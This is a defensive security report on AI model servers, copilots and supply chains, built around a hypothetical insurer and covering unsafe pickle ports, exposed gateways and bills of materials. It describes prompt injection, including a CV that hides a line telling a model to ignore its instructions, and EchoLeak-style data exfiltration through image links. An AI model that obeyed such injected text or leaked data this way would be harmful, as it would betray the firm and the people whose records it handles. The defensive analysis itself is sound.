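# Security of AI model-serving platforms, enterprise copilots and AI supply chains

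## What model servers, copilots and AI supply chains are

A large language model consists of a file of trained numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to continue a piece of text. A model server is software that loads the model and answers requests to it; common examples are vLLM, SGLang, Triton and llama.cpp. A copilot is an AI assistant that can read, and sometimes change, an organisation's mail, files, chats or code. The AI supply chain is everything made by others that goes into such a system: models, data, software packages, containers (programs bundled with whatever they need to run), plug-ins and build tools.

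Attackers can exploit all of these. Many of the risks are the same as for any server or downloaded program, but some are specific to language models, which act on text without a reliable way to identify who wrote it.

A hypothetical insurer with 2,000 employees has bought a vendor-hosted office copilot that works on its staff's mail, chats and files. The insurer also runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, on machines it rents and administers, because its lawyers want the medical details in claims to stay under the firm's control. Claims staff use that model through a small web tool that the insurer's developers wrote. vLLM serves the model, and LiteLLM sits in front of vLLM as a gateway, which is software that routes requests between applications and models and holds the access keys.

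### One question, from the keyboard to the screen

A claims manager asks the office copilot what the firm agreed with a repair shop about late invoices. The model behind the copilot has no information about the repair shop, so the copilot searches first. Microsoft calls this step grounding in its description of how Microsoft 365 Copilot works. The copilot queries Microsoft Graph, the interface to the organisation's data, and adds what it finds to the prompt. The material can come from mail, files, chats and meetings, and Microsoft also lists the public web and user attachments as sources.

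The search runs with the manager's own permissions, so the copilot cannot open a colleague's salary file if she can't. Those permissions don't depend on who wrote the content, so the copilot can also read the many messages in her mailbox from people she has never met.

The combined text then goes to a model. With the purchased copilot, this happens inside the vendor's service, where the insurer can't see it. The insurer can see this step in the claims tool, which sends the text to a gateway called LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* explains that firms use such a gateway so that developers can write to one format for every model and the firm can manage its keys, costs and traffic in one place. An attacker who takes over the gateway may therefore get the keys to every model behind it.

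LiteLLM forwards the text to vLLM, which splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words). The model computes how likely each possible next token is, the server picks one and appends it to the text, and this repeats until the answer is complete. If a model is too big for one machine, several machines share the work and pass intermediate results over an internal network.

The finished answer returns to the browser along the path the request took. The browser turns formatting marks in the answer into headings, links and pictures. If the answer contains a picture's address, the browser may fetch that picture without asking for permission.

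Long before the manager typed her question, one of the insurer's engineers had downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a model hub, or site where people publish and download models. The engineer had also installed vLLM, LiteLLM and the packages they depend on from a public index of Python packages. The copilot's vendor also assembled its service from parts, most of which the insurer cannot see.

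### The basic terms

Remote code execution means that an attacker runs a program of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. The Hacker News (2026) describes a case in the LiteLLM gateway, which let users test a connection to an external tool before saving it. The settings submitted for the test could include a command, which the gateway's own machine would run. Any authenticated user could therefore run commands on that machine. At the insurer, that would have included every developer with a gateway key and anyone who stole one.

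In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server fetch an address that the attacker chose, often one that only the server can reach. Some models accept pictures, which a user may supply as web addresses for the model server to fetch. A malicious user could instead give the address of an administration page on the insurer's internal network, which the server can reach but the user's own laptop cannot. vLLM's *Security* guide advises operators to restrict which sites the server may fetch media from, and to consider switching off redirects, since a permitted site could otherwise forward the server to a forbidden one.

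Deserialization turns stored or received bytes back into program objects, and its risk depends on the format. JSON, a common text format, holds plain values such as numbers, text and lists, and loading it does not in itself let a stranger run code. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can restore almost anything a Python program can build. To do so, a pickle file may name a function for Python to import and call while it rebuilds the object. Whoever writes the file chooses that function and can choose a harmful one. Python's *pickle* documentation warns, "Only unpickle data you trust." Developers have long saved model weights in formats built on pickle, so an engineer who loads a model expecting only numbers may also run a stranger's code.

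Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate can do this without any access to the system.

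That title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next, whether a given token came from the recruiter or the candidate. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Training a model to prioritize its operator's instructions helps, as does marking which text is data, but neither makes the model process instructions and data separately.

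Exfiltration is moving data out to a place that the attacker can read. For example, if an answer includes an image whose address is on the attacker's site and ends with a policyholder's number, the browser sends the attacker that number when it requests the image. An attacker can leak data by combining prompt injection with exfiltration, as in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Labs reported and Microsoft fixed. Willison explains the flaw in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. "Zero-click" means that the attack needs no action by the victim beyond normal use of the product.

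The remaining terms are used to identify and rate flaws, and the LiteLLM flaw illustrates all of them. Its CVE, the public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability, is CVE-2026-42271. Authorised bodies, including software vendors, open-source projects and research groups, assign these identifiers. The flaw's CVSS score, which measures severity from 0 to 10, is 8.7. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its known-exploited list, a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used.

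A CVSS score comes from the answers to a fixed set of questions. For one flaw in vLLM, OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* gives a score of 8.0 and the answers behind it. The attacker must be on the same or a neighbouring network and have some existing privileges. The attack is not complex and needs no action from a victim, and the possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. These answers don't cover whether the insurer runs the affected configuration or whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

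The known-exploited list helps with the second of those gaps. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy such as an update. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including those against a honeypot (a decoy machine set up to attract attacks). Scanning for vulnerable machines and researchers' demonstrations do not count. An entry therefore proves that someone attempted a real attack, but not necessarily that a victim lost anything. A missing entry proves very little, because attacks can go undetected and CISA does not list a vulnerability until there is a clear remedy.

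US government practice has been moving away from the severity score. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive telling federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and defer the rest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, agencies no longer have to rank fixes by CVSS. The directive bases priority on four factors, including whether the public can reach the system and whether the flaw is on the known-exploited list. The insurer is not a federal agency, but it could sensibly use the same factors.

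### Three routes in

An attacker can come in through a network connection by sending a program on the server a request that the program's author did not foresee. The LiteLLM flaw worked this way, and so did a flaw in a vLLM service that passes data between machines. OSV records that an attacker who could reach the vLLM service could send it malicious serialized data and take control of the server. The developers had meant the service to be reachable only from a private network, but an underlying library listened on every network interface of the machine. Attackers do use this route against AI systems. On 2 September 2026 CISA added seven more flaws to its list, and eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) names LiteLLM again among the affected products, along with Starlette, a Python toolkit for building web services.

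An attacker can also get in through a model file, package, container or plug-in that the firm installs, without needing to reach the server. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) describes an example from June 2026. In vLLM versions before 0.22.0, a malicious model on Hugging Face could run code on a server that loaded it if Python was running in optimised mode. vLLM's check against this was an "assert" statement, which Python drops in that mode. The compromise of the LiteLLM package in March 2026 is another example of this route.

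The remaining route is content that the system reads. The attacker writes an email, a CV, a web page or an invoice and waits for a copilot to retrieve it. This doesn't require an open port or a conventional software bug, and a mail filter that looks for malware would find only ordinary text.

Attackers also use the network route and the installation route against ordinary software. Web servers had SSRF and remote code execution flaws long before they were connected to language models, and a poisoned package can harm an accounting program too. AI systems add some complications, chiefly that people treat model files as data when some are closer to programs. But a given flaw on either route usually has a definite remedy, such as installing a new version, closing a port or refusing a file format.

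Prompt injection depends on a model following text, and no update removes it. David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can trick into misusing them. The sensible response is then to limit what the model can do. He favours safeguards that do not rely on a model, and quotes a rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A copilot summarising a stranger's email would then have no more privileges than the stranger. An office copilot is useful largely because it combines strangers' emails with internal files, so a buyer who applies this rule gives up much of that usefulness. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where a firm cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

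### Who can fix what

The vendor makes most repairs to a hosted copilot. Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the full application stack of its Copilot, including the plug-ins and safety systems. When a flaw like EchoLeak is found, the vendor changes its own service and the insurer has nothing to install. The insurer's only way to act sooner is to switch features off.

The maintainers of vLLM and LiteLLM write fixes for the self-hosted model, and the insurer, which may never speak to them, has to notice, test and install those fixes. Sometimes the maintainers decide not to fix a flaw. The vLLM flaw with the score of 8.0 affected only an older engine, off by default since version 0.8.0, in a set-up that the maintainers thought uncommon. Because the repair would have been "fairly invasive", they decided against it and recommended a secure network instead. That was reasonable for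 the project, but it meant that a firm still running the old engine across several machines had to guard its network indefinitely.

| Part | Purchased office copilot | Self-hosted claims model |
|---|---|---|
| Who may open which mail and files | The insurer | The insurer |
| Retrieval and assembly of the prompt | The vendor | The insurer's developers |
| Gateway and model server | The vendor | Maintainers write the fix; the insurer installs it |
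| Model's weakness to prompt injection | The vendor can reduce it | The model's publisher can reduce it in a new version; the insurer chooses the version |
| Display of the answer | The vendor | The insurer's developers |

Several organisations have tried to divide these responsibilities in general terms. Microsoft divides an AI system into platform, application and usage, and assigns security duties to whoever performs the task. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, uses five layers and works through a case in which prompt injection makes a customer chatbot reveal personal data. The model's provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting it. The platform provider is responsible for isolating customers from one another, and the application's developer for the controls that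 should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and handling the incident. In the claims tool, the insurer is both the developer and the deploying organisation, so it would have both sets of responsibilities.

CoSAI says every component should have exactly one accountable party. For hosted applications, however, its summary lists the customer's responsibility as "shared" for four of the five layers and not applicable for the fifth. The buyer and vendor can apply the principle only after they divide each layer into smaller parts and name the party accountable for each part. A customer that runs its own model on rented machines is responsible for all five layers.

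Microsoft recommends that organisations begin with hosted products because these require the least expertise. Microsoft sells such products, but its reasoning holds for a firm without specialists. However, CoSAI lists limited visibility into the model's behaviour and dependence on the provider's safety systems among the risks of buying a finished service.

### Who does the checking

The vendor's security team can read the source code and logs and test a product before release, but it works for the company selling the product. The buyer, here the insurer's own assessor, sees far less of the copilot but knows which files matter and who can open them, and can test the copilot as the insurer has configured it. An independent auditor examines whether a company's controls exist and operate, and issues a report that many buyers can use. CoSAI files such attestations separately from penetration tests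 and red-team reports, in which testers attack the system. An auditor can correctly confirm that a vendor reviews its access rights every quarter even if a carefully worded email can still make the vendor's copilot leak data.

Outside researchers, who work without the vendor's documents, found EchoLeak. They choose their own targets and tend to pick products with many users. They are unlikely to examine the claims tool that the insurer's developers wrote, so either the insurer's own assessor or an attacker will probably be the one to find any flaw in it.

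## Listing the components and finding what is exposed

When someone discloses a new flaw in LiteLLM, the insurer needs to know quickly whether it runs LiteLLM, which version it runs and on which machine, and who can update it. Its assessor therefore begins with an inventory that records each component's exact version and source, the keys and data it can reach, who can connect to it, and who owns it.

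A publisher can change the files in a model repository without changing the model's name, so the name doesn't identify an exact version. Each saved state of a Hugging Face repository has a unique identifier called a commit hash, which CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* uses as the model's version. The guide adds the file name when a repository offers the same model at several levels of numerical precision, as one Qwen3-8B repository does with four files. For software, the assessor should read the version from the running machine, since installation notes go out of date.

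Gateways need a careful inventory entry because of what they store. According to Microsoft (2026), a LiteLLM gateway may hold or retrieve model-provider keys, LiteLLM's own master key, records of users' keys, database connection strings and routing settings. Microsoft was describing a break-in that it thinks probably began at an exposed gateway. One route it considers likely combines the LiteLLM flaw described earlier with a flaw in the web toolkit Starlette, so that the attacker does not need to log in. An inventory that listed LiteLLM but not Starlette would miss the second flaw.

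Caches and plug-ins are easy to forget. A cache that keeps recent answers to save computing time holds the same medical details as the claims files. A plug-in that connects the copilot to a document archive may log in with its own account, which sometimes has access to documents that the employee asking the question can't open.

The insurer's first inventory might look like this:

| Part | Version and source | Keys and data within reach | Who can connect | Owner |
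|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office copilot | Vendor's hosted service; version unknown | Staff mail, chats and files | All staff | Head of IT |
| Copilot plug-in for the contract archive | 2.3, from the vendor's store | An account that can read every contract | All staff, through the copilot | None |
| Claims web tool | In-house code, commit recorded | Claims database; one gateway key | Claims staff | Claims developers |
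| LiteLLM gateway | Container labelled "latest"; version unknown | Master key, users' keys, database password | Claims tool and developers | Platform engineer |
| Answer cache | Redis; version unknown | Medical details in past prompts and answers | Not yet checked | None |
| vLLM server | 0.22.0, from the Python package index | Prompts while it processes them | Gateway; internal ports not yet checked | Platform engineer |
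| Claims model | Qwen3-8B from Hugging Face, commit and file hashes recorded | None of its own | vLLM | Platform engineer |

The assessor already has two gaps in the table to fill. "Latest" means whichever version was newest when the machine downloaded the container, so the platform engineer has to check which version that was. The plug-in and the cache have no owners, and nobody would act on a warning about either until it has one.

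### The AI bill of materials

vLLM alone brings in so many packages that keeping that table by hand would be tedious. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data sets and software in an AI system, which a program can compare with databases of known flaws. The two common formats are CycloneDX, from the OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit, and SPDX, a Linux Foundation project. Both began as formats for ordinary software bills of materials (SBOMs).

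CycloneDX treats a model as a component like any other. Its record gives the model's name and version, the company that built it and the site that supplied it. The company and the site are often different. In the guide's example, Alibaba Cloud built the model and Hugging Face supplied it. A "pedigree" field names the models it was derived from, so a firm that learns of a problem in a base model can find which of the models it runs were fine-tuned from that base. A "model card" section covers the task, architecture, training data, test results and known limitations. The author can also list every file in the repository and mark the list as complete.

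The AI record in SPDX 3.0 has fields for the type of model, its training, its limitations, its use of sensitive personal information and its degree of autonomy. Most of them are optional. To conform to SPDX's *AI* profile, a record must state both the licence the package's maker declared and the licence the record's author concluded applies. A document can therefore meet the profile's own rules and contain almost nothing useful to a security assessor, so a buyer should name the fields it wants rather than ask for "an SPDX file". The format is still changing, and Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026) describes a release candidate with revised AI and data set profiles and a new profile for services. Tools are also appearing that fill in some of the fields automatically, such as Pitloom, which extracts metadata from Python projects and common model formats (SPDX, *News & Announcements*, 2026).

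In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published voluntary guidance on the minimum elements of an AI bill of materials. It sorts them into seven groups: the document itself, the whole system, models, data sets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. For a copilot, the most useful element is the system group's description of data flows, which includes the outside services that the system calls. The working group considered adding a separate element for how much an AI system may decide on its own but chose not to, although it accepted that this could help in judging the damage from a compromise.

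In July, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner bodies, set a baseline for all software, including AI, but added no AI-specific fields. It helps buyers by including a rule that an SBOM's author should state whether missing information is unknown to them or being withheld. CISA concedes that hosted software, such as the office copilot, may change so often that a new list for every change would overwhelm both suppliers and buyers.

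A bill of materials can be wrong because it omits components. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw does not affect them if the flawed component is not on the list. That conclusion is reliable only if the list is complete, and CISA's minimum elements do not cover checking for completeness. CISA suggests that recipients look for unlisted components themselves, for example with binary analysis tools, which examine the finished program instead of its source code. CycloneDX's "complete" mark is likewise only a claim by the list's author.

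A component list can also miss altered weights. CISA lets authors omit files that are not code, and an author could count weights among them. The G7 guidance does call for a hash of the model, a short value that changes if anyone changes the file. A matching hash proves that the insurer has the file the list describes, but the hash will also match if someone tampered with the weights before the author computed it. Model signatures are a separate check that helps establish who published a file.

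A list of components also doesn't show how they are configured. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz tested 3,074 gateways open to the internet. On 294 of them, the administrator key was still the sample value, which exposed the keys that the gateways' operators used to access their model providers. A gateway with the sample key and one with a strong key could have identical bills of materials. The G7 group itself writes that a bill of materials is not enough on its own and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

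### Finding what nobody listed

Staff install AI software without telling the security team, often for good reasons and expecting to use it only for an afternoon. Ollama, a free program for running language models locally, takes minutes to set up. The assessor has to look for such systems from both outside and inside the network.

From outside, the assessor collects every internet address, domain name and cloud account the insurer owns and scans them for anything that responds as a model server, gateway or chat interface would. The scan should cover all 65,535 ports (the numbered connection points on which programs accept traffic), because *Ollama Drama*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, found more than a quarter of 10,600 exposed Ollama servers on a port other than the usual one. For a server the insurer already knows about, *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, suggests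 requesting its list of models from the public internet. If the server returns the list, strangers can use it too. The remedy is to make the server accept connections only from its own machine, or to put it behind a private network or a proxy that requires a login.

An outside scan misses anything behind the firewall, as well as any server that an employee rented with a company card under an address nobody recorded. The assessor can find some of these rented servers in cloud bills and expense claims, particularly from charges for graphics processors. Inside the network, a scan of the office and server address ranges finds running services. Network logs show which machines download from Hugging Face or send requests to model providers, and a search of company laptops for very large files in model formats finds models that nobody is currently running. For copilots, the office suite's administrator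 can list the outside applications that employees have allowed to access their mail and files. Searching the firm's source code for model provider keys usually finds a few experiments as well.

Each component found gets an inventory entry and an owner, or someone switches it off. If the assessor only punishes people for what is found, they will hide other components more carefully.

### What internet scans have counted

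Researchers run the same kind of scan across the whole internet. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, September 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN, which sells private network connections, counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, or addresses where an AI service answers. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a check the web server makes before passing a request to the application.

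A stranger could not necessarily use the other 98%. Many applications let anyone load their front page and then ask for a password, and a test for an HTTP gate does not detect that login. Decoys also inflate such counts, because a decoy good enough to fool an attacker can fool a scanner. Counts can also miss exposed systems, such as the gateways with the sample key, which had a login that did not protect them.

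SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, has the largest count of exposed Ollama servers. Over 293 days, it recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. According to The Hacker News (2026), a little over 30% of the exposed machines were in China, and nearly half of all hosts could call tools, so the model could do more than write text. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity. Because the total includes every host seen during the 293 days, the number open at any one time is probably well below 175,000.

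Censys's broader count includes model servers, gateways, databases and automation tools. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports 267,915 exposed servers in July 2026, up 63% from 164,088 in October 2025. Of the July total, 113,926 ran n8n, a workflow tool that stores the credentials for every system it connects. Censys could read the version on 89% of the n8n servers, and 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. Censys cautions that exposure alone does not prove a server is vulnerable.

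An earlier preview of the same research, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, put the figure at 183,000 in October 2025 and more than 294,000 in early 2026. The company's two published totals for October 2025 therefore differ by about 19,000. Both versions show growth of about 60%, and I'd trust the growth more than either total.

The share of servers that would answer a stranger is harder to measure. Censys sent two harmless questions to the 10,600 Ollama servers it had found, and about 1,500 (14%) answered at least one. Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025) describes a search by Cisco's Talos team that found just over 1,100 servers, about 20% of them with models open to unauthorised use. Intruder, a security firm, sent a one-word greeting to more than 5,000 Ollama servers and got replies from 31% without logging in. It sees a rising trend since Cisco's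 work, but the comparison is weak because Intruder tested only servers that listed a model, while Cisco's total included servers with no active model.

### What strangers do with open endpoints

The simplest abuse is to use someone else's computing time. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse exposed Ollama servers to power autonomous hacking tools* reports a case that the security firm Sysdig observed on 12 June 2026. An attacker had connected an open Ollama server to a hacking tool and used the model to make the tool's decisions. The tool could identify services, match them to known vulnerabilities, write exploit code and attempt break-ins. A server with no model on it is still useful to intruders because they can often download one onto it. Insecurestack points out that a stranger can also delete models or create new ones with hidden instructions, so the owner's staff might get answers shaped by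 an attacker.

Other attackers sell the access. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (mrdecentralize) describes a campaign that Pillar Security followed for about 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. Bots searched the internet and public scan databases for open endpoints, including Ollama and vLLM servers. A second group of machines then checked the endpoints' keys, available models and answer quality. A marketplace sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60% below the usual price. Pillar's decoys recorded about 35,000 attack sessions.

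A session on a decoy may be only a probe, however, and a smaller experiment found little beyond probing. CyberDesserts' *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (2026) covers a decoy that imitated exposed AI services for 72 hours. Visitors knew which AI services to look for and searched systematically for credentials, but the report describes widespread attacks on the models themselves as still at an early stage. Three days on one deployment could easily miss a campaign like the one Pillar saw. For the insurer, both results make the gateway the most urgent component to hide, because it holds the keys these visitors want.

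Evidence that attackers read prompts comes from commercial hosts rather than forgotten servers. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole customers' prompts from three companies that run models for others. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many such companies, dropped the three and removed 125 endpoints from its "zero data retention" category for hosts that promise not to keep prompts. Such a promise does not stop an intruder from copying prompts as they arrive. The insurer avoids that risk by running the claims model itself, but its answer cache holds the same kind of text, and nobody has yet checked who can connect to it.

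## Closing the internal connections of a model server

The insurer's inventory still lists the internal ports of its vLLM server as "not yet checked". Those ports exist because a model server is often several programs working together. A large model may not fit in the memory of one graphics processor, so the server divides the work. Each processor can hold a slice of every layer of the model (tensor parallelism) or a few whole layers (pipeline parallelism). The server can also run several copies of the model to answer more users at once (data parallelism). Some installations use one machine to process the prompt and another to generate the answer. The first machine must then send the second its KV cache, the intermediate results that the model keeps for text it has already processed.

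Some of these messages pass between processors for every token, so any delay slows the answer. PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses for much of this traffic, omits authorization for performance reasons. According to vLLM's security guide, PyTorch also sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. PyTorch's developers assumed that only the cooperating machines could reach the network, so a password check would slow the traffic and add little security.

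Small installations can have the same open ports. The insurer's Qwen3-8B model fits on one graphics processor, but vLLM uses PyTorch's distributed features even on a single machine. When vLLM starts them over TCP, PyTorch by default opens a coordination port on every network interface.

### How one message takes over a server

A process receives network messages by listening on an address and port. If the address is 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, only programs on the same machine can connect. If it is 0.0.0.0 or an asterisk, the process listens on all of the machine's network interfaces, including any connected to the office network or the internet.

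The process then accepts connections from anyone. Many AI projects pass messages with the ZeroMQ library, which does not check a sender's identity unless the programmer sets that up. Finally, the process uses pickle to turn the received bytes back into a Python object. ZeroMQ's Python version has a function, recv_pyobj, that receives and unpickles a message in one step. A single message can therefore run the sender's code with all the privileges of the receiving process, just as a pickled model file can.

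Checking an object after deserialization is too late to stop malicious code from running. LMDeploy, another model server, tested whether a message contained the expected type of object, but VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that the test ran only after deserialization, when an attacker's code would already have run. Version 0.16.0 fixed the flaw.

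### ShadowMQ

In 2024, researchers at the security firm Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for running Llama models, called recv_pyobj on an unauthenticated network port. The function deserializes incoming data with pickle, which Meta replaced with a JSON-based format. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two CVSS scores for the flaw, 6.3 and 9.3, so a firm that prioritized patches by score could have treated it as moderate or critical.

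The researchers then looked for the same pattern elsewhere and found it in most of the major model servers. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, names the pattern and traces part of its spread. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang. The maintainers' responses differed:

| Project | Flaw | Response by November 2025 |
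|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with a JSON-based format, October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the old engine unrepaired; the newer default engine is unaffected |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that messages come from a holder of a secret key, May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format, June 2025 |
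| SGLang | None at the time | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research framework | None at the time | No fix |

Oligo Security lists the vLLM flaw as fixed, but the maintainers chose not to repair it, as described earlier. According to the project's advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, the secondary machines connect to the primary one and unpickle what it sends, so an attacker has to control the primary machine or impersonate it on the network. That makes the flaw harder to exploit than an open port that unpickles messages from anyone.

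The evidence of copying is firm for SGLang and Modular. For Meta and NVIDIA, Oligo shows the same unsafe pattern but doesn't identify any file copied between them, and two teams could easily have chosen the same convenience function independently. Oligo says that documentation rarely warns about recv_pyobj and that code-generation tools such as ChatGPT repeat common examples, safe or not.

Copied code weakens the inventory as a defence. A bill of materials normally lists packages, so it leaves out files that developers pasted in from other projects. When someone publishes a flaw in vLLM, a scanner that relies on the bill of materials will not flag a different server that contains the same flawed code.

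### The pattern after ShadowMQ

SGLang's incomplete fixes left flaws that others later found. On 4 February 2026, Igor Stepansky of Orca Security reported two, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, in the parts of SGLang that generate images and that pass encoded input between processes. Orca Security's *SGLang LLM Framework RCE Vulnerabilities* rates both at 9.8. The image component had a setting for its listening address, but the code ignored it and listened on every interface. The flaws affected only servers on which an operator had switched on one of the two features, which excludes ordinary text-only servers.

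SGLang's maintainers did not reply during the disclosure process, so a researcher at CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, wrote a patch. The patch made the image component listen on localhost by default and read messages as msgpack, but it fell back to pickle if that failed, so an attacker could trigger the fallback by sending invalid msgpack. Orca Security accepted this as a temporary measure only because the localhost default had already closed the port to other machines. The flaws became public in March without an official fix, and CERT/CC's April revision of its note lists version 0.5.10 as the fix.

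The problem continued after that release. Orca had counted more than 20 unsafe deserialization calls across SGLang's code, and in July 2026 CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another, CVE-2026-14890, in an optional backup system for models split across machines. The maintainers had begun moving the code to msgpack, but the setting that allowed pickle messages between processes was still on by default.

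KTransformers, a server for running large models on modest hardware, has a similar history. In April, OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) recorded a scheduler port that listened on all network interfaces and unpickled any data it received. Three months later, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) recorded what looks like the same port in later versions.

LMCache is an add-on that speeds up servers such as vLLM by storing and sharing their KV caches. On 7 October 2026, the security firm JFrog disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2026-105192, before any fixed version existed. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that the flaw affects a mode in which the cache runs as a separate server. While decoding messages, LMCache unpacked one kind with pickle before checking the message type. The cache server listened only on localhost by default,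 but the project's example for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, made it listen on every interface. The official containers also ran it as root, the account with full control of the system.

The maintainers had released version 0.5.6 by 16 October. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists its changes: a msgpack-based format that accepts only approved types, example deployments on localhost, and containers that no longer run as root. When JFrog published, the maintainers had not confirmed six further reports from a single GitHub user, some of which alleged that one customer could read another's cached data.

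An open port can remain unsafe after pickle is removed. llama.cpp has an optional RPC server that lets one machine lend its processor and memory to another, and it uses its own simple binary format. *CVE-2026-137567* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) rates the severity of a flaw in this server at 9.3. A client can ask the server to copy a tensor, an array of numbers, into one of the server's memory buffers. When the destination tensor had no elements, the server did not check that the destination lay inside the buffer. The copy could then overwrite other memory, crashing the server or running the attacker's code. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that build b12658 fixed the flaw on 24 November, two days before its disclosure.

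NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* covers an earlier flaw in the same component, where the server also skipped a check, in that case when a field in the message was zero. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026) covers a third, in which the server kept using memory it had already released. An attacker needs only a connection to the port to exploit any of the three. *Root Cause*, a researcher's analysis of the RPC server, describes its message handling as mostly sound and the lack of authentication and sandboxing as the greater weakness.

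There is little evidence so far that attackers are using these flaws. Orca Security knew of no attacks on the SGLang ports when it published, and the llama.cpp flaw was not on CISA's known-exploited list in late November. This is weak reassurance, since JFrog's advisory gives operators no way to tell whether someone has attacked an LMCache server.

### Whose job it is to close the port

Maintainers of model servers state in their documentation that these ports are for trusted networks only. vLLM's guide calls all traffic between machines "insecure by default" and tells operators to isolate it. llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* advises against using the RPC server on an untrusted network, and the project's documentation calls it "fragile and insecure". Under llama.cpp's policy, flaws in its web server don't count as vulnerabilities if they are in features that the project does not recommend for untrusted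 environments. The maintainers have a reasonable argument for this approach. Only the operator knows the network, and authentication would add delay and set-up work to every installation, including the many that don't need it.

Researchers answer that the projects' own instructions lead people to break the assumption. Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* describes another pickle flaw, CVE-2026-7301, on a port whose default address in the code is localhost. However, SGLang's official installation guide uses 0.0.0.0 in every serving example, and its official container configuration shares the host machine's network. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) gives 0.0.0.0 as the default for the same port. If Antiproof read the code correctly, that is not the default, but someone who follows the guide will end up with that address. The examples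 use 0.0.0.0 because localhost inside a container normally means the container itself, so a server that listened only there could not receive requests from outside. This becomes a problem when one setting opens both the port for users and the port for internal messages.

An operator can follow the documentation and still end up with an open port. In the vLLM flaw described earlier, the operator had supplied a private address, but an underlying library still listened on every interface. According to OSV's record, PyTorch used the address only for outgoing connections. PyTorch's developers said the behaviour was intentional, and vLLM worked around it in version 0.8.5. Nobody can fairly blame the operator for that, or for the SGLang component that ignored its own address setting. Someone who starts llama.cpp's RPC server on an office network despite the warnings is much more to blame. LMCache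 falls in between, with a safe default but an unsafe official example.

Even a well-kept private network cannot be trusted once an attacker controls one machine on it. The insurer's gateway, the machine outsiders are most likely to attack, must be able to reach vLLM.

### Five checks, in order

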